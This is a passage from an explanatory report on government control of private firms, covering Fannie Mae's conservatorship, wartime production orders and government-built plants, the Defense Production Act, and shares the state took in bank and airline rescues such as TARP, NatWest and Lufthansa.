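The sweep took less cash over the longer run than those four years suggest. The Treasury let the firms keep some of their profits starting in 2019, and they have kept all of them since 2021. If Fannie Mae had gone on paying $11.7 billion a year from 2013 to 2025, it would have paid about $152 billion, on top of about $31 billion before then. That total of about $183 billion is almost the same as what it actually paid. The sweep made a larger difference to what Fannie Mae still owes, because each dollar of profit it keeps adds a dollar to the liquidation preference, the amount the Treasury must receive before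 other shareholders get anything.

| Fannie Mae and the Treasury | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Paid in by the Treasury since 2008 | 119.8 |
| Dividends paid to the Treasury | 181.4 |
| Treasury's liquidation preference, 30 September 2026 | 238.0 |
| Treasury support still available | 113.9 |

The Treasury's liquidation preference in Fannie Mae is about twice the amount it invested, even though Fannie Mae has already paid it dividends exceeding that investment by more than $60 billion. Dividends do not reduce the preference, and the agreement mostly forbids Fannie Mae to pay it down.

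### *Collins v. Yellen*

Shareholders sued over the profit sweep, and the Supreme Court decided one of their cases, *Collins v. Yellen*, in June 2021. One of their two arguments was that a conservator has to preserve a firm's assets, so FHFA had exceeded its powers by giving away all the profits. The Court rejected this. The 2008 law let FHFA act in its own interests as well as the firm's, which the Court read as including the public's interests, and the law barred judges from interfering with a conservator who stayed within those powers. The Court found that FHFA could reasonably have concluded that the sweep kept the Treasury's support from being used up on dividends.

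Their other argument was that Congress had unlawfully barred the president from dismissing FHFA's director without cause. The Court agreed but did not undo the sweep. It sent the case back for lower courts to decide whether the restriction had harmed shareholders, and they found that it had not. Shareholders did better with a separate claim that the sweep broke the promise of fair dealing implied in their share contracts. In 2023 a federal jury in Washington awarded them $612 million, a small sum compared with the payments to the Treasury.

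The ruling on dismissal has probably mattered more than the ruling on the money. President Biden replaced FHFA's director on the day of the decision, and any president can now choose who runs the two firms. The suit was meant to loosen the government's hold on them, but it gave the White House more control.

### The position in late 2026

The Trump administration discussed selling shares in the two firms in 2025, but discussion faded in 2026. On 20 October the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that he imagined "the next year, the year after, we will be tackling the ownership structure" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). By mid-November Pascus (2026), in *How the push to privatization fell apart*, described the effort as over and linked its collapse to the president and Bill Pulte, FHFA's director.

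Government control has meanwhile become more direct. Fannie Mae's second-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports that FHFA's director has chaired the firm's board since March 2025 and that the agency's chief lawyer also sits on it. National Mortgage News' *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae* (2026) reports that the dismissals took place in August 2026. Pulte, FHFA's director, had also become the government's intelligence chief in June, and analysts quoted in Martinez's *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions* (2026) expected this to delay privatisation further.

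The administration has also used the firms as instruments of policy. In January President Trump called in a post for mortgage bond purchases that implied the two firms would buy $200 billion, with the aim of lowering mortgage rates. By the end of October their holdings had grown by $57.6 billion, according to figures from the housing economist Tom Lawler published in *Lawler* (McBride, 2026). The gap between yields on mortgage bonds and government debt narrowed sharply the day after the post but later grew to its widest since the previous summer.

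Fannie Mae is in good health by ordinary measures, but its regulatory capital is still below zero. Fannie Mae (2026) reported net income of $4.2 billion for the third quarter, and its net worth reached $119.6 billion (Once, 2026, *Fannie Mae posts strongest quarter in a year*).

### Why only one takeover ended

The Federal Control Act required the president to return the railways within 21 months of proclaiming peace and let him return them earlier on his own authority. The limit never took effect because the Senate rejected the peace treaty, so Wilson could lawfully have kept the railways past March 1920. Making federal control permanent, however, would have required a new law. Fannie Mae's conservatorship has no end date, so it continues if officials do nothing. Neither the firm nor FHFA may even seek to end it without the Treasury's consent, except by putting the firm into receivership,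 a process for winding it up. Layton attributes the conservatorship's length to a handful of policy decisions under four presidents, including the Obama White House's choice not to push for change in its first term. ProPublica's *We've Nationalized the Home Mortgage Market. Now What?* calls that choice politically astute.

By 1920 the railways were losing public money, and voters could see the losses in the Treasury's accounts and in their fares. Handing the railways back stopped the losses. Fannie Mae, by contrast, makes money, so releasing it from state control would be expensive for the Treasury. At the end of June 2026 the firm was $208 billion short of the capital that FHFA's rules require, including safety buffers. At the rate it earned in the first half of 2026, it would need more than 13 years to close the gap from profits.

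The Treasury could cut that gap to about $87 billion by treating its preferred shares in Fannie Mae as repaid. Those shares account for $120.8 billion of the company's net worth, but the rules do not count them as capital. The investor Bill Ackman, whose fund has long held shares in both firms, wants the Treasury to do this and to finish releasing both firms before 2028 begins. *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman* (McAlinden, 2026) reports his figures for the two firms together as $191 billion advanced and $300 billion paid back. His opponents can answer that the payments were contractual dividends, charged for support that no private investor would offer in September 2008. If the Treasury accepted his view, it would give up a claim that is very large on paper, mostly to the benefit of whoever holds the common shares.

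The railway unions failed to keep the lines under federal control, even though they had close to two million members and workers behind them, a clear stake in the outcome and a detailed plan. Their defeat counts against the checklist's assumption that organised beneficiaries keep a measure in place. Shippers wanted the lines returned to private management with the Commission overseeing rates, and investors wanted adequate rates. The Transportation Act offered something to both.

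Far more people depend on the present arrangement at Fannie Mae, which guarantees $4.1 trillion of mortgages. Investors accept a low return on its bonds partly because the Treasury stands behind it, and this makes loans cheaper for borrowers. If a release from government control made investors demand an extra quarter of a percentage point, the added cost would eventually reach about $10 billion a year. Ackman predicts the opposite because he thinks private ownership would remove the fear of political interference, but he would keep the Treasury's support for a fee. Small lenders also benefit from the present arrangement, because the Treasury's agreement forbids Fannie Mae to offer better prices to large lenders.

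Politicians also gain from control. Ackman argues to Republicans that a future Democratic administration could use the firms against them, and Democrats could make the same argument about the bond purchases. These fears could give both parties a reason to support releasing the firms, but the party in office has less reason to act on them.

The railways were going concerns taken for a war that ended, while Fannie Mae was insolvent. This simpler explanation accounts for the difference in the early years of the conservatorship, but not since 2012, when the firm returned to profit and the panic was long over. Two speakers at an event described in Columbia Business School's *17 years after financial crisis, can Fannie Mae ever truly go private?* thought releasing the firm would take several years of coordination between the Treasury and FHFA. They added that the debate had come to focus on how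 the government could profit from its stake.

The Treasury's warrant for 79.9 percent of the common shares expires on 7 September 2028, the twentieth anniversary of the takeover. That deadline might force a decision, but the Treasury and FHFA can amend the warrant at any time, so they could extend it.

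## Wartime production orders and government-built factories

A government that takes over a firm has to run it. Production orders are less work for officials because the managers stay and the government only decides which work comes first. When no suitable factory existed, the American government paid for one and found a company to operate it. It used both methods on a huge scale in the Second World War and still uses them.

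### One order in a valve factory

The American government issues priority orders even in peacetime, roughly 300,000 a year for defence alone. Each must include a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement certifying the order for national defence, according to a guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department office in charge of the system. The two ratings are DO and DX. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6* puts DO orders ahead of all unrated ones, and DX orders ahead of both.

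Suppose a factory can make 100 valves a week and has promised 500 to a group of breweries by the end of week five. A shipyard with a Navy contract then orders 200 valves for the end of week four, with a DO priority rating. *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, generally requires the factory to accept the order and bars it from charging the shipyard more than it would charge others. The factory makes the shipyard's valves in weeks three and four, so the breweries get 300 valves on time and the other 200 up to two weeks late. The breweries cannot claim damages, because the law protects a firm whose rated work delays its other customers.

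Now suppose a DX order for 300 valves, also due in week four, arrives before any of this work begins. The factory can make only 400 valves by week four, so the DX customer gets its 300, the shipyard gets 100 on time and 100 a week late, and the breweries wait until week six for their first delivery.

The rating also passes down the supply chain. When the factory orders brass castings from a foundry, it attaches the shipyard's rating, and the foundry must rearrange its own schedule. One Navy contract can therefore change the schedules of firms that have never dealt with the Navy. The Federal Register's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) amended the rules to spell out that each order down the chain must carry all four elements.

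A priority order determines which customers are supplied first, but it does not increase the supply of brass. If officials rate more orders than the foundries can fill, a high rating becomes meaningless, as the railway tags did in 1917. An allocation deals with this by dividing up the material itself. Officials estimate how much copper the country will have over the next three months and give each user a fixed quantity.

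### The War Industries Board

In the First World War the United States relied mainly on priority ratings. The War Industries Board's ratings affected a factory's access to coal and freight cars as well as its place in a supplier's queue. No statute let the Board punish a firm that refused to comply, so it depended on the agencies that controlled fuel and trains. When carmakers resisted a cut in civilian production in 1918, Bernard Baruch, the Board's chairman, threatened to stop their coal and freight cars, and they agreed.

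The Board began lifting its controls within days of the armistice, and Wilson closed it at the end of the year. Some manufacturers were sorry because they expected prices to collapse. Early in 1919 the Commerce Department set up an Industrial Board under George Peek, who had worked for Baruch, to agree on stable prices with one industry after another. It settled prices with the steelmakers, but the Railroad Administration, the biggest buyer of rails, refused to pay those prices, and the Industrial Board had disbanded by the summer.

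The persistence checklist fits the War Industries Board well. Many of its leaders were executives on loan from their companies, so it had no permanent staff to argue for keeping it, and it had no law of its own that could outlast the war. The industries that wanted price protection had a reason to keep something like the board, but the cost fell on another part of the government, which noticed immediately.

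### The Controlled Materials Plan

The War Production Board also began with priority ratings, but it had more legal force because Congress set criminal penalties in March 1942 for firms that ignored its orders. In February it had stopped the production of civilian cars. But the armed services had given their top rating to far more work than industry could do. They then added higher ratings, so an order that ranked first in 1941 could be well down the list by the summer of 1942.

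The Board first asked each large manufacturer to report its own needs, but according to Time magazine, red tape caused the scheme to fail. The Board replaced it with the Controlled Materials Plan, which the investment banker Ferdinand Eberstadt drew up in six weeks in the autumn of 1942. Under the plan, fourteen "claimant agencies", including the War and Navy departments and an office for civilian supply, received quarterly allotments of steel, copper and aluminium (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943).

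Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who divided theirs among their suppliers. In 1943 the shipyard would have sent the valve factory an allotment of, say, ten tons of copper with its order, and the factory would have used that allotment to buy from a brass mill. *Controlled Materials Plan*, the War Production Board's own account, compares the system to bookkeeping in which no agency can overdraw. If the Navy wanted more landing craft, it had to decide what to build less of. The Board controlled the totals and left the details to people who knew the programmes.

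The Controlled Materials Plan probably deserves only part of the credit that many histories give it for breaking the bottlenecks of 1942. It took partial effect in April 1943 and full effect in July, and American munitions output peaked that November, so most of the increase came before the plan covered all production. The plan may have helped keep output high and prevented waste, but a production index would not show that clearly.

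After Japan surrendered in August 1945, the Board revoked most of its orders within weeks. Manufacturers had civilian customers waiting, and few wanted to keep asking Washington for steel.

### The Defense Production Act

The controls returned after five years. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and in September Congress passed the Defense Production Act. Officials brought back priority ratings that autumn and the Controlled Materials Plan in 1951. Congress let four of the Act's seven titles expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

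| Title | Power | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority orders and allocations | In force until 11 December |
| II | Requisitioning property | Expired in 1953 |
| III | Loans, guarantees and purchases to expand production | In force until 11 December |
| IV | Price and wage ceilings | Expired in 1953 |
| V | Settling labour disputes | Expired in 1953 |
| VI | Limits on consumer and property loans | Expired in 1953 |
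| VII | Definitions and general provisions | Partly permanent, otherwise in force until 11 December |

The expired titles of the Defense Production Act had affected almost everyone. Price and wage ceilings annoyed both shopkeepers and unions, and credit limits meant larger deposits on cars and houses. The surviving titles mostly affected manufacturers, many of whom welcomed the work. The government had also lost a public dispute over emergency control in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman's seizure of the steel mills to prevent a strike was unlawful. Truman had relied on his constitutional powers, not on the Act.

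Congress has renewed the surviving titles at least 53 times, by the watchdog's count. The 2014 and 2019 renewals ran for five and six years (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but some others were much shorter. Over the past 40 years the Act has lapsed at least twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The first lapse overlapped with the Gulf War, and the Pentagon kept placing priority orders under older statutes. Given so many renewals, the sunset clause seems to have seldom forced a real choice about whether to keep the powers, though it does give members of Congress a regular occasion to change them.

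Most of the changes have widened the Act. GAO found that defence contractors suffered less than other firms in the shortages of 1973 and 1974 because they had priority ratings, and it proposed extending the ratings to civilian programmes such as energy. Congress opened the system to energy projects in the 1970s and classed energy as a strategic and critical material in 1980. Later amendments extended the Act to natural disasters and the protection of critical infrastructure. Others let firms in certain foreign countries count as domestic sources for Title III money, as Levin (2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst, told a House subcommittee.

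The Act's statement of policy even favours solar and wind power, as Farber (2026) points out in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* Presidents of both parties have used the wider definition. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush invoked the Act in January 2001 to keep natural gas flowing to California, and Donald Trump used it for medical supplies in 2020. Joe Biden used it for clean energy and, in 2023, to require reports from AI developers.

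Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion Title III fund from which the Energy Department set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The legal step was a short presidential finding in April 2026 that gas capacity was essential to national defence. In October the department's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced plans for up to $150 million more for oil refineries.

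Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the law has become a general tool of presidential economic intervention. The energy grants support this criticism, at least for Title III. But the government still uses the Act for its original purpose. In a June 2026 memorandum on munitions and supply chains, Trump told the defence secretary that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*).

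The Defense Production Act (DPA) cost little for decades, despite its broad reach. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion since the 2020 fiscal year, $10 billion of it for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion for 2027, more than twice the total for the previous seven years. If Congress grants the request, this emergency power will become a large spending programme.

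By late 2026, Congress was keeping the Act in force through short extensions. The defence bill of December 2025 moved its expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap budget law then moved it to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). On 3 December, Senate leaders were still assembling a package of year-end bills to follow the stopgap law (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026).

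If Congress misses the date, the power to issue new ratings under the Act will lapse, but four provisions have no end date. Three of them protect firms from damages claims, allow rivals to make joint plans for defence, and authorise the review of foreign takeovers. The Act once imposed price ceilings, but the fourth provision forbids any president to use it to control wages or prices without the consent of Congress.

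A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031. The committee in charge approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no matching bill by August. The House bill would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also make it easier for the president to pay firms, by raising the cap on the money that the Act's fund can carry over from $750 million to $2 billion.

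### The Defense Plant Corporation

A priority order is useless if no factory can fill it. In 1940 many companies were reluctant to build weapons plants that might stand idle after the war. That August the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, created the Defense Plant Corporation to take on that risk for them.

In a typical deal, a company that the Army or Navy wanted as a supplier designed a plant and supervised its construction, while the Defense Plant Corporation paid for it and kept the title. The corporation then leased the plant to the company, often for a nominal rent when all the output went to the government, and usually gave the company the first chance to buy it after the war. The company brought its own managers and engineers, so the government did not have to run the plant.

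The Defense Plant Corporation spent about $7 billion on some 2,300 projects. By 1945 it owned most of the country's capacity to make synthetic rubber, magnesium and aircraft engines, and more than half of its aluminium capacity. Large companies ran most of the plants because they had the staff. The economist Robert Gordon later pointed out in *$45 Billion of U.S. Private Investment Has Been Mislaid* (1969) that studies of business capital had left out government-owned factories used by private firms, which made wartime industry look more productive than it was.

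In the Surplus Property Act of 1944, Congress told officials to discourage monopoly when disposing of the plants and gave the attorney general a say in large sales. Often, though, only the company that had operated a plant was able to use it. The government spent about $200 million on a steelworks at Geneva, Utah, and sold it in 1946 for $47.5 million to U.S. Steel, which had run it and was already the largest steelmaker in the country.

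Britain had a similar system of "shadow factories", which the state built from 1936 and car companies managed. Rover made its first Land Rovers in one of them, at Solihull, in 1948.

### Aluminium after Alcoa

In 1940 Alcoa made all of the new aluminium produced in the United States. The wartime expansion at first strengthened its position, since the Defense Plant Corporation paid for smelters and Alcoa operated nearly all of them. Its one new rival was Reynolds Metals, a foil maker that borrowed from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation and began smelting in 1941.

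In March 1945 a federal appeals court ruled that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the market for aluminium ingots. The court postponed a remedy because the government was about to dispose of smelters big enough to change the industry by themselves. Officials ended Alcoa's leases and offered the plants to others. Newcomers also needed Alcoa's patented process for refining the ore, which Alcoa agreed in January 1946 to license free of charge for a government-built refinery. Reynolds took over that refinery, and Henry Kaiser, a shipbuilder with no experience of aluminium, took over another, along with smelters and a rolling mill in Washington State. Both paid roughly a third of what their plants had cost to build.

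By 1950 Alcoa had about half of American smelting capacity, Reynolds about 30 percent and Kaiser about 20 percent. That year the district court declined to break up Alcoa but ordered its main shareholders to give up their holdings in either Alcoa or its Canadian sister company. During the Korean War the government promised, under the Defense Production Act, to buy surplus metal from firms that expanded, and more producers entered the industry in the following years.

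Some competition would probably have come without the war, since the antitrust case dated from 1937. But a court would have had to split up a working company, which judges dislike doing, whereas the government could sell its own property to someone else. The resulting competition was limited, since three firms sold nearly all the metal and tended to charge the same price.

### Synthetic rubber

Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about 90 percent of America's natural rubber. The country had until then made only small quantities of synthetic rubber. Baruch, back in public service, led a committee that told Roosevelt in September 1942 to put one official in charge of a crash programme. The government paid about $700 million for 51 plants. Tyre companies ran the plants that made the rubber, while oil and chemical companies made most of the ingredients. The firms shared patents and technical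 results. Output passed 700,000 tons a year before the war ended.

The government disposed of its aluminium plants within a few years but kept the main rubber plants for a decade. Officials doubted that synthetic rubber could compete with natural rubber once trade resumed, and they did not want to depend on Asian plantations in another war. The Korean War seemed to prove them right. In 1953 Congress passed a law requiring the plants to be sold in a way that would create a competitive industry, and in 1955 the government sold more than twenty of them for well over $200 million.

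The big tyre makers bought plants, but so did Shell, Phillips and a group of smaller rubber companies that would otherwise have had to buy from their larger rivals. The new owners soon expanded. The programme's effect is easier to judge than it is for aluminium, because there was hardly any industry to begin with. Private firms might eventually have built one as the chemistry improved, but surely not as quickly. The programme was less successful at encouraging invention. The economist Robert Solo, who studied it in the 1950s, thought that firms required to share their results had little reason to contribute their best ideas.

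The sales are also relevant to the checklist because in both industries the government wanted to give up ownership, and each plant had a buyer who would profit if it did. No comparable group stood to gain from keeping the factories public.

### The atomic monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 imposed peacetime controls on the atomic industry unlike those any other American industry has faced. It gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material and the facilities that produced it, so nobody could buy the uranium plants. Private firms could not own a reactor or patent an atomic weapon. Information about weapon design or the production of nuclear material was secret from the moment it existed, even if its author did not work for the government.

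Congress relaxed its restrictions on private nuclear power in 1954, partly because it feared that Britain and the Soviet Union would be first to sell the technology. Companies could now build and operate reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. Congress allowed private ownership of fuel in 1964. Electricity companies held back until Congress limited their liability for accidents in 1957. The first large civilian plant opened that year at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with a reactor that the Atomic Energy Commission owned and a local utility operated. Uranium enrichment remained a government business until the 1990s.

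Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and divided its work between a safety regulator and what became the Department of Energy. The weapons complex and the national laboratories survived. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge had been wartime sites, and the government later added others such as Argonne, Brookhaven and Livermore. Contractors now run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories under an arrangement much like the Defense Plant Corporation's leases, except that the contractors have no option to buy.

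The wartime emergency explains less of this state control than it may seem to. Britain and France also made atomic energy a state activity after 1945, though the French government had not taken part in the wartime project. All three countries did so because of the bomb. State control began in an emergency, but it probably lasted because the danger continued after the war. No company had owned the industry before, so nobody was demanding its return. Secrecy also hid most of the cost from voters, as the checklist would predict.

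### Effects on places and on research

*The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development and Economic Mobility* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2024) compares counties that received large government-financed wartime plants with similar counties that did not. Planners had placed these plants outside the major cities to protect them from attack, not simply where they expected growth, which makes it easier to separate the plants' effects from growth that would have happened anyway. The plant counties kept more well-paid manufacturing jobs for decades. Men born there before the war later earned about $1,200 a year more, or 2.5 percent, than men from the comparison counties, and those with poorer parents gained most. Garin and Rothbaum attribute these gains mainly to the jobs available to the men as adults, and less to a better childhood.

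Taylor Jaworski (2017) found a less encouraging result in *World War II and the Industrialization of the American South*. Southern counties that received more wartime investment boomed during the war but did not grow faster than other Southern counties afterwards. In *Did Big Government's Largesse Help the Locals?*, Joseph Cullen and Price Fishback (2006) found that military spending of all kinds had virtually no effect on the growth of local consumption per person. These findings can all be true, because a big new factory may permanently change a small place, while an extension to an existing plant or a contract for uniforms has little lasting effect.

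Research money seems to have had stronger effects. During the war, the Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities for work on radar, medicines and other projects. *America, Jump-Started*, by Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat (2023), compares places and technologies that received a lot of this money with others that received little. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends before 1940 but diverged during the war, and the gap kept widening after the Office closed in 1947. Within 25 years, the most heavily funded clusters were producing about 50 percent more patents a year, and high-technology employment had grown there too.

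The Office chose laboratories that were already strong, so part of the difference may reflect promise that the earlier patent counts did not capture. Many of the same places also received later military contracts, and it is hard to say how much of the growth the wartime money would have produced without them. Because all of these studies compare one place with another, a county's gain would overstate the gain to the country if its plant or laboratory drew engineers away from somewhere else.

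## Shares and conditions taken in exchange for rescue money

The American government could sell its wartime factories because it owned them. When it gives cash to a failing bank or airline, it gets no claim on the firm unless it asks for one. It can also make the firm accept rules about pay, jobs or dividends. In the American bank and airline rescues, most of these claims and rules ended within a few years. Washington may hold the shares it has bought since 2025 for longer, because it bought most of them without a rescue and has not said when it will sell.

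### Common shares, preferred shares and warrants

The owner of a common share, the ordinary kind, can vote, receives a dividend if the directors declare one, and gets whatever is left once everyone else has been paid. A preferred share usually carries no vote. It pays a fixed dividend, which the firm must pay before common shareholders receive anything, and if the firm fails, its owner is paid after the lenders but before common shareholders. A warrant is a right to buy common shares at a fixed price, so it pays off only if the shares rise above that price.

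A government that buys common shares takes the largest risk and gets the most control. Preferred shares are closer to a loan, but regulators count them as capital because the bank has no deadline to repay them.

### Goldman Sachs and the Capital Purchase Program

The Treasury first planned to use TARP to buy banks' bad mortgage assets. In October 2008 it switched to buying preferred shares in the banks, which was quicker because nobody had to value each bad asset. Officials called this the Capital Purchase Program and presented it as support for "healthy" banks, according to ProPublica's *Goldman Sachs*, a ledger of that bank's dealings with the government.

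The Treasury Department's term sheet, *TARP Capital Purchase Program*, let a bank sell the government preferred shares worth 1 to 3 percent of its risk-weighted assets, which count riskier loans more heavily, up to $25 billion. The dividend was 5 percent a year for five years and 9 percent after that. The Treasury also received ten-year warrants to buy common shares worth 15 percent of its investment. For three years, a bank needed the Treasury's consent to raise its common dividend or buy back shares. It also had to follow limits on executive pay for as long as the Treasury held any of its preferred shares. The government gave up nearly all voting rights but could appoint two directors if a bank missed six dividends.

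Goldman Sachs' *Form 8-K* (2008), a filing for investors, reports that the bank sold the Treasury $10 billion of preferred shares on 28 October 2008. The bank owed $500 million a year in dividends on them, rising to $900 million from late 2013. The Treasury also received a warrant to buy about 12.2 million shares at $122.90 each, for a total of $1.5 billion, or 15 percent of its investment.

Goldman bought back the preferred shares on 17 June 2009, after paying $318 million in dividends. It then had to agree a price for the warrant. According to City A.M.'s *Goldman is finally free from Tarp*, it offered $600 million and then accepted the Treasury's demand for $900 million, which a rising share price pushed up to $1.1 billion. That is about $90 for each share the warrant covered. Goldman's shares were trading near $160, so using the warrant at once would have gained the Treasury about $37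 a share. The rest of the price was for the nine years left on the warrant. The Treasury did well, since the bank paid more than any of the valuations the Treasury had considered, according to *Goldman Really Did Overpay for Its TARP Warrants* (2010).

Goldman Sachs' announcement, *US Taxpayers Make 23 Percent Return* (2009), gives the annualised gain in its title. Another Goldman Sachs *Form 8-K*, from a few weeks before the Treasury's deal, describes the sale of $5 billion of preferred shares paying 10 percent to Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, which also received warrants for 43.5 million shares. For each dollar invested, Berkshire got twice the dividend the Treasury did and about seven times as many warrants.

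The Treasury offered generous terms because it wanted every large bank to join, including those that could manage without the money, so that taking it would not mark a bank as weak. The economists Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales, in *Paulson's Gift* (2010), estimated that the share purchases and the FDIC's debt guarantee together raised the value of the largest banks' shares and debt by $130 billion, at a cost to taxpayers of $21 billion to $44 billion. On that estimate the rescue created far more value than it cost, but the banks' investors got the gain.

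### Sums recovered and dates of exit

| Rescue | Public money | Gain or loss | Last holding gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Purchase Program | $204.9 billion | +$16.3 billion | by September 2023 |
| AIG | $182.3 billion committed | +$22.7 billion | December 2012 |
| General Motors | $49.5 billion | −$10.5 billion | December 2013 |
| NatWest | £45.5 billion | −£10.5 billion | May 2025 |

Through the Capital Purchase Program, the Treasury bought shares in 707 institutions. By September 2021 it had received $226.8 billion, including $12.2 billion in dividends and interest and $8.1 billion from selling warrants, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2021). That is $21.9 billion more than it paid out. The official lifetime gain is lower, presumably because it allows for the government's borrowing costs.

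The large banks left the programme quickly, but many small ones could not. When 218 banks remained, the Treasury explained in *An Update on the Wind Down of TARP's Bank Programs* that it had no power to force a bank to repay. It therefore auctioned its preferred shares in some banks to private investors. By 2021 one bank remained, owing about $12 million.

Whether the government made or lost money on AIG depends on which shares one counts. The Treasury put $67.8 billion of TARP money into the insurer and lost $15.2 billion of it, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023). But the Treasury also held AIG shares from outside TARP, which came from the Federal Reserve's original loan, and it sold those for $17.5 billion. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock* (2012) reports a combined gain of $22.7 billion for the Treasury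 and the Federal Reserve. Of this, $17.7 billion went to the Federal Reserve, which had lent against AIG's assets and earned interest.

At General Motors the Treasury exchanged most of its loans for common shares and owned 61 percent of the company when it left bankruptcy in July 2009. By December 2010 the Treasury had recovered $23.1 billion, including the proceeds of the company's return to the stock market the month before. It needed roughly $53 a share on its remaining 500 million or so shares to break even, but the public had paid only $33 in the November offering. The Treasury sold the rest over the next three years for about $32 a share on average. It finished on 9 December 2013, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Treasury sells rest of GM stock, ends bailout with $10.5-billion loss* (2013). A year later it sold its remaining shares in Ally Financial, formerly General Motors' lending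 arm. Reuters' *Washington closes out last big position in Wall Street bailout* (2014) describes that stake as the last big holding of the bailout.

It could have waited for a better price, as the British government did with little success.

### NatWest

Between October 2008 and December 2009, the British government put £45.5 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland (renamed NatWest Group in 2020). Most of the money bought ordinary (common) shares at an average of about £5 each, and the state's stake reached 84 percent. A separate company, UK Financial Investments, held the shares so that ministers would not run the bank.

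The bank then lost money every year until 2017 because of bad loans, the sale of unwanted businesses and settlements over American mortgage bonds. Ordinary shareholders bear such losses first, so the state bore most of them. The government began selling in August 2015 at £3.30 a share and sold its last shares on 30 May 2025. By then it had recovered about £35 billion, including dividends and fees. That left a loss of £10.5 billion, not counting almost 17 years of interest on the money the government borrowed to buy the shares. It did better with Lloyds, where it sold its last shares in 2017 and gained about £0.9 billion on the £20.3 billion it had paid.

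Ministers defended the NatWest loss as the price of preventing a collapse in 2008. That reasonably justifies the original purchase, but not why the state kept shares for the next 16 years. Each government could see that selling the shares for less than the state had paid would put a loss in the headlines, while waiting would have no effect that voters would notice. The visible cost of selling, which the checklist asks about, seems to matter more here than any belief that banks belonged in public hands, since both Labour and Conservative governments said from the start that they meant to sell.

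### The airline rescues of 2001 and 2020

The Air Transportation Stabilization Board received 16 applications for the 2001 loan guarantees and backed about $1.6 billion of loans to six airlines. It turned down United three times. Successful applicants had to show a credible business plan, which usually meant concessions from workers and creditors. Most also gave the government warrants. America West's warrants covered 18.75 million shares at $3 each, about a third of the company. After America West merged with US Airways in 2005, the combined airline paid $116 million to buy them back.

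The payroll support of 2020 and 2021 had less demanding financial terms and stricter rules on conduct.

| | Loan guarantees, 2001 | Payroll support, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | No condition | No forced layoffs or cuts in pay rates until 30 September 2020; later rounds ran to 31 March and 30 September 2021 |
| Buybacks and dividends | Nothing in the act; limits in individual loan agreements | Banned, until 30 September 2022 under the last round |
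| Executive pay | Frozen for two years for most people earning over $300,000 | Frozen above $425,000 and reduced above $3 million, until April 2023 under the last round |
| Repayment and warrants | Full repayment; warrants settled case by case | Notes for 30 percent of aid above $100 million; warrants worth 10 percent of the notes |

An airline that received $1.1 billion in the first round kept $800 million as a grant. It owed the other $300 million over ten years, at 1 percent interest for the first five, and gave the Treasury warrants on $30 million worth of its shares. An executive who had earned $11 million in 2019 could receive up to $7 million, made up of $3 million plus half of the remaining $8 million.

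The warrants were small because the grants were meant to pass through to employees. In 2024 the Treasury sold its warrants in 11 airlines for just over $550 million, about 1 percent of the payroll money.

### Lufthansa

In June 2020 Germany's Economic Stabilisation Fund agreed to a package worth up to €9 billion for Lufthansa, the country's largest airline, including a €3 billion loan from a state bank and private lenders. The fund paid about €300 million for 20 percent of the shares, at €2.56 each, well below the market price. Most of the rest was in "silent participations", which resemble preferred shares. Lufthansa had to stop paying dividends, limit managers' pay and accept two supervisory board members nominated by the government. The European Commission, which must approve state aid in the European Union, also required Lufthansa to give up some take-off and landing slots at Frankfurt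 and Munich.

Lufthansa repaid the silent participations in November 2021, and the fund sold its last shares in September 2022. The fund received about €1.07 billion for the shares, a gain of roughly €760 million. Relative to their purchase price, this is the best return of any rescue described here, and the state had exited in little more than two years.

In May 2023 the EU's General Court nevertheless annulled the Commission's approval, after challenges by the rival airlines Ryanair and Condor. It found that the Commission had wrongly assumed Lufthansa could not raise any of the money on the market. It also found that the aid gave Lufthansa too little incentive to buy out the state quickly, such as a price that rose over time, and that the Commission had underestimated the airline's market power at airports other than Frankfurt and Munich. Lufthansa appealed, and the Commission opened a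 new investigation in 2024. A rescue can make a profit for taxpayers, as this one did, and still harm competitors that got no help.

### Spirit Airlines in 2026

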